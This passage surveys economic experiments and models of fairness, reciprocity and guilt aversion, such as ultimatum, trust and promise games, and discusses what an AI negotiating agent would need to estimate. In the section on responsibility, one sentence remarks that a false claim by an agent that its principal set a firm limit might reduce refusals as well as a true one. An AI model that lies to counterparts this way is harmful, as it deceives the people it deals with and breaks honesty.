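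These results may depend on who took part. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) found that people outside economics gave equality considerably more weight than economists did. Later studies support them. Many used a test designed by Kerschbamer, in which people choose between an equal split and various unequal ones, some that put them ahead and some that put them behind. Fehr and Charness compare the results:

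| Type | Five student samples | Four surveys of the general population |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |

An agent that learned about people from student experiments would overestimate how selfish people are and underestimate how much they dislike inequality. But the general population is also hard to characterise, because the measured share of inequality-averse people varies widely. It was 23% in Denmark, 42% in the United States, and 65% and 68% in two surveys of the same German panel.

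Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) instead estimated each type's preferences from the data. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) reproduces one of their results, which divides people into three types. About 41% had an α of −0.16, 47% had −0.07 and 12% had 0.44. A negative α means that someone values the other player's payoff even when behind. With these values alone, the threshold formula implies that 88% of people would accept almost any offer, which contradicts decades of ultimatum game results. This is probably because Bruhin and colleagues estimated people's reactions to kind and unkind treatment separately from α. In an ultimatum game, α may capture both a dislike of being behind and resentment of the person who made the offer.

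### The dispute over calibration

The four values of α in the first table are central to a long dispute. Fehr and Schmidt paired them with β values of 0, 0.25, 0.6 and 0.6, then asked whether the same four types could explain behaviour in other games, which they called a crude first test. The two market games were easy to explain. In one, competition pushes the price up to $10 whatever the bidders' preferences, and in the other, a single selfish responder among the five is enough to bring the equilibrium offer down to zero.

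In a public goods game with four players and a return of 50 cents to each for every dollar contributed, only those with a β of at least 0.5 would consider contributing. Even they would stop if they knew that one of the four was a free rider, because they would hate to earn less than that player. The chance that four random people all have a β of 0.6 is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, so the model predicts almost no contributions. Across the studies Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round.

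In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, about 80% of group members contributed everything in the final round when they could punish one another. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, full cooperation is an equilibrium if the group has enough members who would contribute and pay to punish free riders. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61% of randomly formed groups would meet this condition. But contributing nothing is also an equilibrium in those groups, so the model doesn't guarantee cooperation.

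In a 2005 pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, Avner Shaked argued that Fehr and Schmidt had neither calibrated their model properly nor explained the other games with it. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, extended the criticism and used it as an example of why the field needed stricter standards. They objected that ultimatum data do not determine a unique distribution of α and β. They accepted that the model did no worse than the selfish one in the market games and in public goods games without punishment. But they objected that, for the game with punishment, Fehr and Schmidt had used results from groups that stayed together, which cooperated more than groups whose members changed. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had switched to a different distribution in three later papers on contracts, in which 60% of people are selfish and 40% have an α of 2 and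 a β of 0.6.

Fehr and Schmidt replied in *On Inequity Aversion* (2009) that they had never claimed the distribution was unique, only that it was consistent with the data. They said they had switched from four types to two because four made the contract games too tedious to solve, and that they had used the same two in all three papers. They considered it an achievement that their model matches the selfish model's success in markets without assuming that everyone is selfish. In *Blaming the Messenger* (2009), Eckel and Gintis called the criticism deeply flawed. Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had disputed any of their facts.

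An agent's best offer depends heavily on the distribution it assumes. In the two-type version, people with an α of 2 reject anything below 40%. An agent that offers everyone 40% earns 0.60 on average, and one that offers almost nothing earns nearly as much. An offer of a third, which was the best choice with four types, now earns only 0.40. Fehr and Schmidt could reasonably simplify the distribution to interpret an experiment, but an agent that has to name a price needs acceptance rates from people like its counterpart in a similar situation.

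Binmore and Shaked prefer to explain behaviour by social norms, which people bring into the laboratory and which the way the game is presented triggers. They could be right, but Fehr and Schmidt object that norms can explain any result after the fact unless there is a theory of which norm a situation will trigger. An agent would need such a theory, because it has to predict the response before it makes an offer.

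### What carries over from one game to another

Some of the model's predictions, such as the effect of competition between bidders, do not depend on the exact distribution. In an experiment by Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007), an employer could either pay a generous wage in advance and hope for hard work, or promise a voluntary bonus afterwards. The model predicts that the bonus works better whatever the mix of selfish and fair-minded people, and employers chose it 88% of the time. The model was less accurate about the size of the bonus, predicting an average of 6.2 when the actual average was 10.4. An agent can rely on the model with more confidence to predict which arrangement will work better than to predict how much people will pay.

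The weights change with the situation. From 289 estimates in 40 articles, Nunnari and Pozzi calculated an average α of 0.47 and an average β of 0.33. Fehr and Charness report separate averages from a later version of the analysis. In games where both players make decisions, α averaged 0.73 and β 0.21. In dictator games, α averaged 0.27 and β 0.39. With these values of α, the threshold formula gives about 30% for games where both players make decisions and 17% for dictator games. An agent that learned α by watching people play dictator games would make offers that many of them would refuse in a negotiation.

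Inferring one preference from another is also risky. In Fehr and Schmidt's four types, people who hate being behind also dislike being ahead, but Nunnari and Pozzi found almost no correlation between estimates of α and β (0.04). Their data are mostly group averages, so this is weak evidence about individuals. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) tested individuals directly by having the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Inequity aversion helped predict the group's overall behavior but did less well for individuals. A seller's angry refusal of a low price therefore tells the agent little about whether the seller would share a windfall or do their part of a joint task.

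Even a correct α is of little use if the agent is wrong about what the person considers fair. Fehr and Schmidt took equality as the standard because their players were strangers with randomly assigned roles. Outside the laboratory, people often think someone has earned a larger share. In an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues (2007), pairs of people made investments, luck determined whether each return was high or low, and each person then said how to divide the combined proceeds. Suppose one player invests 100 and turns it into 400, while the other invests 50 and turns it into 100. Someone who wants equal shares would give each player 250. Someone who rewards investment but not luck would give the first player 333, and someone who thinks people should keep whatever they produce would give the first player 400.

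Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 44% of their participants held the first view, 38% the second and 18% the third. In a later study of Norwegian and German students, the figures were 23%, 43% and 35%. If the first player asks for 400 because they sincerely believe that people should keep what they produce, they may refuse a later deal that gives them any less than that. An agent that mistook the request for selfishness might expect them to accept a small share in the next negotiation.

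## Reciprocity and perceived intentions

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder compares what each player would get and ignores how the offer came about. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) tested whether responders behave this way, using an ultimatum game in which the proposer had only two ways to divide 10 points. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder (8-2), and the other changed from game to game. Each of 45 responders said in advance which offers they would accept.

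The table shows how many people refused the 8-2 split, using the counts in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*. The last column comes from *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006), in which 111 students in Zurich rated the kindness of different divisions of 10 Swiss francs from −100 to +100.

| Proposer's other option | Responders who refused 8-2 | Average kindness rating of 8-2 |
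|---|---|---|
| 5-5 | 20 (44%) | −70.6 |
| 2-8 | 12 (27%) | −47.7 |
| 8-2 again, so no real choice | 8 (18%) | −31.5 |
| 10-0 | 4 (9%) | −9.1 |

(In the questionnaire, the proposer could also choose 2-8 in the first row and 9-1 in the last.)

People were about five times as likely to refuse an 8-2 split when the proposer had passed over an even split as when the proposer had passed over keeping everything. A model based on outcomes alone can't explain this difference, because it has to predict the same refusal rate in all four games. An inequity-averse responder, for example, refuses 8-2 if their α is above 1/3, whatever the proposer's other option was.

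The proposer's best offer also depends on the other option available. When 5-5 was the alternative, offering 8-2 earned 4.4 points on average, less than the 5 points from an even split, which nobody refused. When the alternative was 2-8, offering 8-2 earned 5.9 points and offering 2-8 earned about 2. An agent therefore needs to estimate how likely the counterpart is to accept each offer, given the other offers the counterpart thinks the agent could have made.

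Outcomes still matter, since 18% of responders refused an 8-2 split when the proposer had no choice. The balance between outcomes and intentions may shift with age. Sutter's *Outcomes versus intentions* found that children, teenagers and university students all responded to the proposer's intentions, but the children and teenagers refused unequal offers much more often than the students did.

### Rabin's kindness function

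Reciprocity is a willingness to give something up to reward intended kindness or punish intended unkindness. Economists model it with psychological games, which Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced in 1989. In these games, a player's utility depends on beliefs as well as on everyone's actions.

*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) uses an example to show why beliefs are necessary for judging intentions. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers opera and the other boxing. Suppose you think your friend is going to the boxing. If your friend expects to meet you there, the choice is good for both of you. If your friend expects you to be at the opera, they are giving up a pleasant evening to spoil yours. Your friend does the same thing in both cases, so whether you should be angry depends on what you believe they expect. A belief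 about someone else's belief is called a second-order belief.

Rabin's model turns such judgements into numbers. The payoffs below are for a prisoner's dilemma, with player 1's listed first. X sets the size of the stakes.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4X, 4X | 0, 6X |
| Player 1 defects | 6X, 0 | X, X |

Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to cooperate. Player 1 can then give player 2 either 4X, by cooperating, or nothing, by defecting. Rabin takes the midpoint, 2X, as the equitable payoff. (The midpoint leaves out wasteful options, which are those that another option could improve on for one player without hurting the other.) Player 1's kindness is

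(payoff given to player 2 − equitable payoff) ÷ (highest possible payoff for player 2 − lowest)

Cooperating has a kindness of (4X − 2X)/4X = 1/2, and defecting has a kindness of (0 − 2X)/4X = −1/2. Player 1 works out player 2's kindness in the same way, based on what player 1 thinks player 2 expects. Player 1's utility is then

own payoff + other's perceived kindness × (1 + own kindness)

If both players expect cooperation, player 1 sees player 2's kindness as 1/2. Cooperating gives player 1 a utility of 4X + 1/2 × 3/2 = 4X + 0.75, and defecting gives 6X + 1/2 × 1/2 = 6X + 0.25, so player 1 prefers to cooperate if X is below 1/4. The same is true of player 2, so mutual cooperation is then what Rabin calls a fairness equilibrium, in which each player does what they most want given their beliefs, and all the beliefs are correct.

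If both players expect defection, each sees the other's kindness as −1/2. Defecting then has a utility of X − 0.25 and cooperating −0.75, so mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stakes.

Kindness always lies between −1 and 1/2, so money outweighs it when X is large enough. This fits the earlier evidence from Indian villages, where responders rejected almost no offers when a year's income was at stake. But Rabin did not specify the units of X, so an agent cannot use the model to determine how many dollars count as large.

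The model also doesn't count forced cooperation as kind, so if player 2 has to cooperate, player 1 feels no gratitude and defects. Rabin acknowledges that this is too extreme. Students in Falk and Fischbacher's study gave a 2-8 offer an average kindness rating of +41 even when the proposer had no alternative, compared with +62 when the proposer could choose any division.

### Games in which players take turns

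Rabin's model is for games in which both players choose at the same time. In a game with turns, it allows an equilibrium in which the second player would cooperate even after the first had defected, because it doesn't require the second player's choice to be the best one at points that play isn't expected to reach. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) corrected this with a model in which players update their beliefs about each other's intentions after every move, and each choice has to be the best one given those beliefs.

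Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also measure kindness in money, so kindness keeps its influence as stakes rise. The kindness of an offer is the amount it gives the responder minus the midpoint between the most and the least the proposer could have offered, again ignoring wasteful options. If the alternative to 8-2 is 5-5, the midpoint is 3.5 and the kindness of 8-2 is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5.

Falk and Fischbacher combine intentions with inequity aversion. Their kindness term is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, multiplied by an intention factor between 0 and 1. For an 8-2 offer, the difference is 2 − 8 = −6. The factor is 1 if the proposer could have offered more without ending up behind the responder. If no better offer was possible, the factor is ε, which varies from person to person and reflects how much they mind unintended inequality. If the only better offer would have put the proposer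 behind, the factor is between ε and 1, and it shrinks the further behind the proposer would have been. When that better offer is 2-8, the factor falls to ε.

The next table applies both definitions to the four small ultimatum games, assuming that proposers expect responders to accept.

| Other option | Refused 8-2 | Kindness of 8-2, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Kindness of 8-2, Falk and Fischbacher |
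|---|---|---|---|
| 5-5 | 44% | −1.5 | −6 |
| 2-8 | 27% | −3 | −6ε |
| 8-2 | 18% | 0 | −6ε |
| 10-0 | 9% | +1 | −6ε |

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure rates 8-2 as least kind when the alternative is 2-8, but people refused it more often when the alternative was 5-5. Responders seem not to have blamed proposers for declining to take the smaller share. The measure also implies no refusals in the last two games. Falk and Fischbacher's model correctly predicts the most refusals in the first game, but it predicts the same rate for the other three.

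A later online experiment with 427 responders at the University of Hamburg produced a similar result. Refusals of 8-2 did not consistently increase as the offer fell further below Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's midpoint. Falk and Fischbacher's model did better when the proposer had two options. When the proposer had four, it predicted the same refusal rate in five games, but the actual rates ranged from 48% to 62%. If an agent has records of how people responded to an offer alongside particular alternatives, it should trust those records over either model.

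### Several equilibria and one decision

An agent needs a single forecast to act on, but these models often allow several equilibria. Rabin's analysis of the game of chicken gives an example. Suppose two negotiators can each insist or back down. If both insist, each loses $2. If only one insists, that person gains $2 and the other gets nothing. If both back down, each gains $1. When the negotiators care enough about kindness relative to these stakes, it is a fairness equilibrium for both to insist and also for both to back down.

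An agent that wants only money should insist if the counterpart will back down, and back down if the counterpart will insist. If p is the probability that the counterpart insists, then insisting earns 2 − 4p on average and backing down earns 1 − p, so the agent should insist only if p is below one third. The theory gives no value for p, so the agent has to estimate it from what similar people have done, or from what this person has said or done so far.

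Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model has an equilibrium of the ultimatum game in which the proposer makes an offer that the responder is certain to refuse, because each believes the other wants to hurt them. *Testing Theories of Fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2000) gives a stranger example. Suppose a player can take 5 or 6 points from someone who has 12, and expects the victim to spend 6 points on revenge for losing 5 but nothing for losing 6. The player then expects the victim to end up with 1 point after losing 5, but 6 points after losing 6. Taking 5 therefore looks less friendly, and the victim's anger at it makes sense within the model. An agent could rule out this equilibrium as implausible only by using knowledge of people that the model doesn't contain.

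An agent's expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If it expects hostility and opens with a threat, it may well provoke hostility, and its records will then seem to confirm its model.

### Do people reward kindness as readily as they punish unkindness?

People often return money in trust games, but gratitude is only one possible reason. If each player starts with $10 and the investor sends $5, which is tripled, the investor has $5 left and the trustee has $25. A trustee who strongly disliked being ahead would send back $10 so that both had $15, whether or not the investor had meant to be kind. Others may return money because they would feel guilty about disappointing the investor. Pelligra (2011) varied what the players would get if the investor did not trust, so that trusting was kind in some versions and unkind in others. Trustees were equally trustworthy in all versions, contrary to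 Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model.

Gift-exchange experiments also began with a strong result. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993) kept employers and workers anonymous and in separate rooms. Employers offered wages well above the minimum, and workers nearly always put in much more than the minimum effort. But the effect is fragile. Charness, Frechette and Kagel found that it shrank sharply when they gave participants a table of how wages and effort determined each side's payoff. Gneezy and List (2006) hired people for six hours and told some of them that they would earn more than the advertised wage. Those workers did more at first, but were no more productive than the others by the end of the day. A one-off gift may have more effect when the response is also a single act. In a field experiment with about 10,000 letters asking for donations, people who received a large gift with the letter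 were 75% more likely to give than those who received none.

Several early experiments found that intentions made little or no difference to rewards. Falk and colleagues suggest several reasons. In some of these experiments, a reward also increased the total payoff, so people who liked a larger total would have paid it anyway. In some, the first mover could be more or less generous but could not do harm, so the contrast between kind and unkind intentions may have been too weak. In one, people played ten rounds against different opponents, and earlier rounds may have affected later ones.

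Their own experiment avoided these problems. Two players started with 12 points each and played only once. The first could take up to 6 points from the second or give up to 6, and the experimenters tripled gifts. The second player could then give points back one for one or spend points to punish, with each point spent reducing the first player's total by 3. The second players, 33 students in Zurich, chose a response to every possible move.

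When the first player gave 6 points, the second players gave back 6.6 on average, a little over a third of the 18 they had received. When the first player took 6, the second players spent 2.7 points to impose a loss of 8.1. Of the students, 61% rewarded at least once and 55% punished at least once. About a third did one but never the other, so someone's readiness to retaliate is an imperfect guide to whether they will return a favour.

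### Offers from a random device

*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) compared ultimatum offers from a person who stood to gain with offers from a random device. People accepted lower offers from the device. Falk and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the experiment. The people who faced human proposers had to make decisions for both roles before learning which one they had, which may have changed how they judged offers. In one condition, participants believed that offers made by the experimenters came from other people, and some may have realized this was false.

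Falk and colleagues ran a second version of their game in which dice determined the first player's move. The odds matched how often people chose each move in an earlier experiment, and the second players in both versions saw these odds. The table shows how the second player's response changed the first player's points, and how many points the first player ended with on average.

| First player's move | Effect of response, person chose | Effect of response, dice chose | Final points, person chose | Final points, dice chose |
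|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.1 | −1.4 | 9.9 | 16.6 |
| Takes 3 | −4.7 | −2.3 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| Does nothing | −0.9 | −0.8 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| Gives 4 | +4.6 | +1.7 | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| Gives 6 | +6.6 | +1.4 | 12.6 | 7.4 |

When dice chose the first player's move, 30% of second players never rewarded or punished, whereas every second player responded to at least some moves when a person chose them. People responded much less to the dice but still responded, so they cared about both intentions and outcomes, as Falk and Fischbacher's model assumes.

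Suppose an AI agent makes the first move and its principal wants as many points as possible. The agent's best move is to give 4 points if people respond to it as they would to a person, but to take 6 if they respond as they did to the dice. An agent that learned from games between people could therefore choose the wrong move if its counterparts saw no intention behind what it did, because it would expect too much gratitude for a generous opening and too much retaliation for a greedy one.

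But an AI agent differs from dice in ways that could matter to the counterpart. The dice had no aim, and the first player had no influence over them. An agent chooses among alternatives, and a principal decided to use it, told it what to pursue and keeps what it earns. A seller who gets a poor offer from a buyer's agent may resent the buyer even without thinking the software meant any harm. How people respond to AI counterparts needs to be tested in experiments, and may depend on whom they hold responsible.

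Responsibility also depends on what the counterpart thinks the agent was free to do. Falk and colleagues note that politicians and business leaders often claim to have no alternative, and that people find it harder to blame someone who really had none. An agent whose principal has set a firm limit could reduce refusals by saying so. A false claim might work equally well as long as the counterpart believed it.

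## Guilt aversion and promises

A trustee in a trust game may return money because the investor is counting on it. Economists call this motive guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expected. It differs from gratitude, since the trustee might hate to disappoint even an investor who was only after a profit. Economists model guilt aversion, like reciprocity, with psychological games.

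Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, give the standard definition. A person who feels what they call simple guilt has

utility = own payoff − θ × (what they believe the other person expected − what the other person gets)

The bracketed term is zero if the other person gets at least as much as they expected. θ measures how sensitive someone is to guilt. For a person with a θ of 0.5, leaving someone $6 short of what they expected is as bad as losing $3.

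### How a promise can lead to cooperation

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested the idea with a trust game. The investor can stay out, which gives both players $5, or go in. If the investor goes in, the trustee can keep $14 and leave the investor nothing, or cooperate. If the trustee cooperates, the trustee gets $10 and the investor rolls a die for a five-in-six chance of $12, which is worth $10 on average. A selfish trustee would keep the $14, so a selfish investor who foresees this would stay out.

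Let τ be the probability that the trustee thinks the investor assigns to cooperation. The trustee believes that the investor expects 10τ dollars. Keeping the $14 gives the trustee a utility of 14 − 10θτ, and cooperating gives a utility of 10. (Charness and Dufwenberg assume that a trustee who cooperates feels no guilt about an unlucky roll.) The trustee therefore cooperates if θτ is at least 0.4.

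If τ is 0.5, only trustees with a θ of 0.8 or more cooperate. If the trustee promises to cooperate and thinks the promise has raised the investor's estimate to 0.8, the required θ falls to 0.5. A trustee with a θ of 0.6, who would have kept the money without the promise, now cooperates. The promise would have no such effect if the trustee thought the investor didn't believe it.

Some people may mind being blamed more than causing disappointment, so Battigalli and Dufwenberg model the two separately. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob can each steal $2 from Cleo, who expects to keep it. If Ann's θ is 1.5, simple guilt stops her from stealing, because her utility would be 2 − 1.5 × 2 = −1. But if she minds only blame, and Cleo would suspect her and Bob equally, her utility from stealing is 2 − 1.5 × 1 = 0.5. The die in the trust game similarly reduces blame, because an investor who gets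 nothing cannot tell whether the trustee cooperated.

### Telling guilt apart from other motives

Inequity aversion, reciprocity and a plain preference for keeping one's word could also make the trustee cooperate. The table shows how four changes to the game would affect a trustee with only one of these motives. The trustee knows about each change, and everything else stays the same.

| Change to the game | Guilt aversion | Inequity aversion | Reciprocity | Keeping one's word |
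|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game, a friend convinces the investor that the trustee will cooperate | More willing | No effect | Less willing | No effect |
| The trustee sends a promise that never arrives | No effect | No effect | No effect | More willing |
| The investor gets an extra $20 whatever happens | No effect | Less willing | No effect | No effect |
| A computer makes the investor's choice to go in | No effect | No effect | Less willing | No effect |

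Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect on the reciprocal trustee in the first row. An investor who expects cooperation also expects the trustee to end up with $10 instead of $14, so going in looks less generous. If reciprocity were the trustee's only motive, the investor's belief in a promise would give the trustee a reason to break it.

### What happened when people could send messages

Charness and Dufwenberg had each pair of participants play the game once at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In some sessions, one player could first write the other a message. They also ran a version in which both players got $7 if the investor stayed out.

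| Payoff if the investor stays out | Who could send a message | Investor went in | Trustee cooperated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 each | Trustee | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 each | Investor | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 each | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 each | Trustee | 47% | 49% | 31% |

(Trustees chose without knowing whether the investor had gone in, so every trustee made a choice.)

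Only messages from trustees made a clear difference. Of the trustees who wrote that they would cooperate, 79% did, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. In the $7 version, going in was worth an average of $8.33 to the investor after a promise and $1.60 without one. An AI agent in the investor's position could have used this difference without knowing why people keep promises.

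To test the guilt explanation, Charness and Dufwenberg asked trustees to guess what probability of cooperation the investors who went in had expected. In all five conditions, trustees who cooperated guessed higher than those who didn't. In the $5 version, being able to send a message raised the trustees' average guess from 46% to 64%, which lowers the guilt sensitivity θ required for cooperation from 0.87 to 0.63.

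But guesses differed much less than behaviour did. Trustees who promised guessed 63% on average, compared with 55% for those who could have promised but didn't. If guilt alone explained why one group cooperated so much more, almost half of trustees would need a θ in the narrow range between 0.63 and 0.73. Some of those who promised had probably intended to cooperate anyway, and others may have wanted to keep their word whatever the investor expected.

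Concern about what the experimenters would think does not seem to explain the results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results when the experiment was repeated under a double-blind procedure. The wording of the promise matters more. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let trustees send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they did without any messages. An agent that asks someone to tick a box marked "I will deliver on Friday" shouldn't expect this to work as well as a promise in the person's own words.

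### Promises kept for their own sake

A promise usually both commits the person who makes it and raises the hopes of the person who receives it. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated these effects by switching partners. Pairs of students in Jena exchanged messages, and most promised to cooperate. The computer then made one member of each pair the trustee, who chose between keeping €14 and cooperating. Half of the trustees got a new partner and could read that partner's earlier conversation. The partners didn't know whether they had been switched, so a promise they had received should have raised their hopes equally in either case.

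The table shows results for deciders who had made a promise. The third column gives their average estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the partner expected cooperation.

| Partner at the time of the decision | Cooperated | Estimated expectation |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| Someone who had received another person's promise | 54% | 0.76 |
| Someone who had received no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

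People were much more willing to keep their own promise than to meet expectations raised by someone else's. A comparison of the last two rows shows that another person's promise clearly raised the estimated expectation but hardly changed behaviour. Guilt about disappointing people cannot explain this pattern, and Vanberg concludes that people value keeping a promise in itself. They may still feel guilty when they break one, but the guilt comes from breaking the promise rather than from disappointing someone.

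Vanberg's game differed from the earlier one in ways that may have strengthened this motive. Both players could make promises before they knew who would decide, so keeping a promise often meant honouring a mutual agreement. The partner also couldn't stay out, so nobody had taken a risk by trusting the decider. The results show that promises have an effect separate from expectations, but expectations could matter more when someone takes that risk.

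### Telling people what the other person expects

People who cooperate may also assume that others would do the same and that investors expect it. Their own choice would then shape their guess about what the investor expects, rather than the reverse. Psychologists call it the false consensus effect when people assume that others think as they do.

In *Testing guilt aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010) avoided the problem by telling people what their partners actually expected. The partners had guessed how people in the other role would behave and could earn money for accuracy. They didn't know anyone would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

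Ellingsen and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind in Sweden and Norway. The correlation between generosity and the partner's guess was −0.08 in a dictator game with 84 pairs, 0.09 in a trust game with 88, and −0.07 in a repeat of Charness and Dufwenberg's game with 44. In that last experiment, trustees who cooperated had seen an average guess of 42%, compared with 46% for those who kept the money. These samples are too small to rule out a modest effect, and the trust game result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3. Still, the results suggest that false consensus produced at least some of the earlier link between beliefs and cooperation.

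A correlation near zero could also hide strong reactions in opposite directions. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015) proposed in *Surprising gifts* that some people not only dislike falling short of expectations but also enjoy exceeding them. Suppose two people learn that the recipient expects $5 instead of $2. One raises a gift from $2 to $5 to avoid guilt. The other had planned to give $4 as a pleasant surprise, but gives only $1 now that $4 would disappoint. The average gift stays at $3, although both people changed what they gave. In the paper's dictator games, recipients' expectations strongly affected giving. Some people gave more when the recipient expected more, and others gave less.

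The balance between the two reactions may depend on the game. In *Public goods games and psychological utility*, Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2017) studied contributions to a common pot and found that both reactions mattered, but guilt aversion mattered more. An agent that tells everyone how much its principal is hoping for could therefore persuade some people and discourage others.

### Recent tests of guilt against other motives

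The newest experiments give conflicting results on how common guilt aversion is. In *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025) estimated trustees' preferences with a model that allowed for both guilt and reciprocity, then tested the effects of disclosing them. They found that preferences varied from person to person, but guilt aversion was the most common motive. Disclosure also changed choices and beliefs in the direction the theory predicts.

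In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) tested guilt against inequity aversion by making cooperation more valuable to the investor. In the ordinary version of the game, each player got €4 if the investor stayed out and €8 if the trustee shared. A trustee who took everything got €11 and left the investor with nothing. In the other version, the investor got €8 for staying out and €16 if the trustee shared, while the trustee's payoffs stayed the same.

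If guilt drives trustees, they should share more in the second version, because taking everything causes a bigger disappointment. Sharing costs the trustee €3 in both versions, so the threshold for sharing falls from θτ ≥ 3/8 to θτ ≥ 3/16. An inequity-averse trustee should share less in the second version, because sharing leaves them €8 behind. The proportion who shared fell from 44% in the first version to 20% in the second.

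Trustees in the second version also thought investors expected less. Their average estimate of τ fell from 0.35 to 0.20, which weakens guilt but not by enough to explain the result, because the required θ still falls slightly at these averages, from 1.07 to 0.94. Only one of the 64 trustees consistently behaved as guilt aversion predicts, compared with nine who behaved as inequity aversion predicts and 25 who always took the money.

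The experiment was small, with 32 trustees in each version, and it doesn't show that guilt is rare everywhere. In most trust games, living up to the investor's expectations also makes the payoffs more equal, so guilt and inequity aversion favor the same choice. Stringhi made them favor opposite choices, and inequity aversion had the stronger effect. An agent should therefore be cautious about relying on a counterpart's guilt when its principal would end up with much more than the counterpart.

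### What an agent would have to estimate

To predict cooperation from guilt, an agent needs to know what the counterpart gives up by cooperating, how much the other side gains, how θ varies between people, and what the counterpart thinks the other side expects. It also has to decide whose expectations count, since a counterpart may feel guilty about letting down the principal but not about letting down a machine.

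An AI agent may be able to work out the costs and benefits from the deal itself, but estimating θ is harder. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's basic model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's θ, which they call "clearly farfetched". They suggest treating θ as unknown and assigning probabilities to its possible values. The estimates also have to allow for people who give less when others expect more.

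The counterpart's belief about what the principal expects, τ, is the hardest of all to observe. Even an agent that knows exactly what its principal expects doesn't thereby know τ. Asking the counterpart may not help much, because people may base their answer on what they have already decided to do. Telling the counterpart what the principal expects may not settle τ either, because the counterpart has good reason to suspect that a negotiator is exaggerating. In Ellingsen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the guesses were credible because the people who made them didn't know anyone would pass them on.

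Actions are an unreliable guide to expectations too. An investor who cares only about money should give up $7 to go in only if they think the chance of cooperation is at least 70%. But in Charness and Dufwenberg's $7 version without messages, investors who went in put the chance at only 36% on average. They were giving up $7 for an expected $3.60, so a trustee who inferred high expectations from their choice would have been wrong.

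## Limited reasoning, error and models learned from data

The investors who gave up $7 for an expected $3.60 may have been generous or made a mistake. People who don't care about fairness can still depart from the selfish equilibrium prediction if they choose carelessly or stop reasoning after a step or two. An agent that takes these mistakes for kindness will predict badly once mistakes become expensive enough for people to avoid them.

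### Choice with error

Quantal response is choice with error, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. The usual version, called logit, gives this formula for a choice between A and B:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−precision × (utility of A − utility of B)))

Here e is about 2.72. Someone with a precision of zero chooses at random, and someone with a very high precision almost always picks the better option. People make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff.

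Suppose a selfish responder in the $10 ultimatum game has a precision of 1 per dollar. This responder refuses an offer of $5 less than 1% of the time but refuses $0.50 38% of the time, because refusing the smaller offer is a less costly mistake.

McKelvey and Palfrey built such errors into equilibrium in 1995. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone makes errors at the rate the formula gives and correctly anticipates how often the others will make them. A selfish proposer who knows that the responder has a precision of 1 does best to offer about $1.95, which the responder accepts 88% of the time. The responder would reject an offer of five cents almost half the time. So the proposer looks fairly generous, although neither player cares about the other.

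### When error looks like fairness

People might refuse 38% of $0.50 offers because 38% of them would rather have nothing than accept an unfair share, but selfish responders with a precision of 1 would refuse just as often. The two explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them, which is called an identification problem.

The passing game described earlier has the same problem. At the last move, 18% of players passed, which cost each of them $1.60. They may have been generous, but a selfish player with a precision of 1 would pass by mistake about 17% of the time. An agent playing that exact game doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because its best move depends only on the 18%. If the amounts were ten times larger, it would need to know, because selfish players would almost never pass by mistake, while generous players might still pass.

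Experimenters can distinguish between error and fairness as explanations for refusals by changing the stakes or the other player's share. The table shows how often people would accept an offer if error alone caused refusals, and how often they would if fairness alone did.

| Offer | Selfish responders with a precision of 1 | Error-free responders, 38% of whom refuse unfair offers |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 out of $10 | 62% | 62% |
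| $5 out of $100 | 99% | 62% |
| $0.50 out of $1 | 62% | 100% |

In the second row, refusing by mistake costs ten times as much, so selfish responders stop doing it. Inequity-averse responders still refuse, because their acceptance threshold is a share of the money. In the last row, the responder gains the same $0.50 as in the first, but the split is even, so nobody has a fairness reason to refuse.

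Real responders match neither column. When Slonim and Roth raised the stakes 25-fold, responders refused low offers about half as often. If responders were selfish and refused only by mistake, with constant precision, they would have refused almost none. But precision may not stay constant. If people judge a mistake by the share of the money they lose, higher stakes won't reduce errors.

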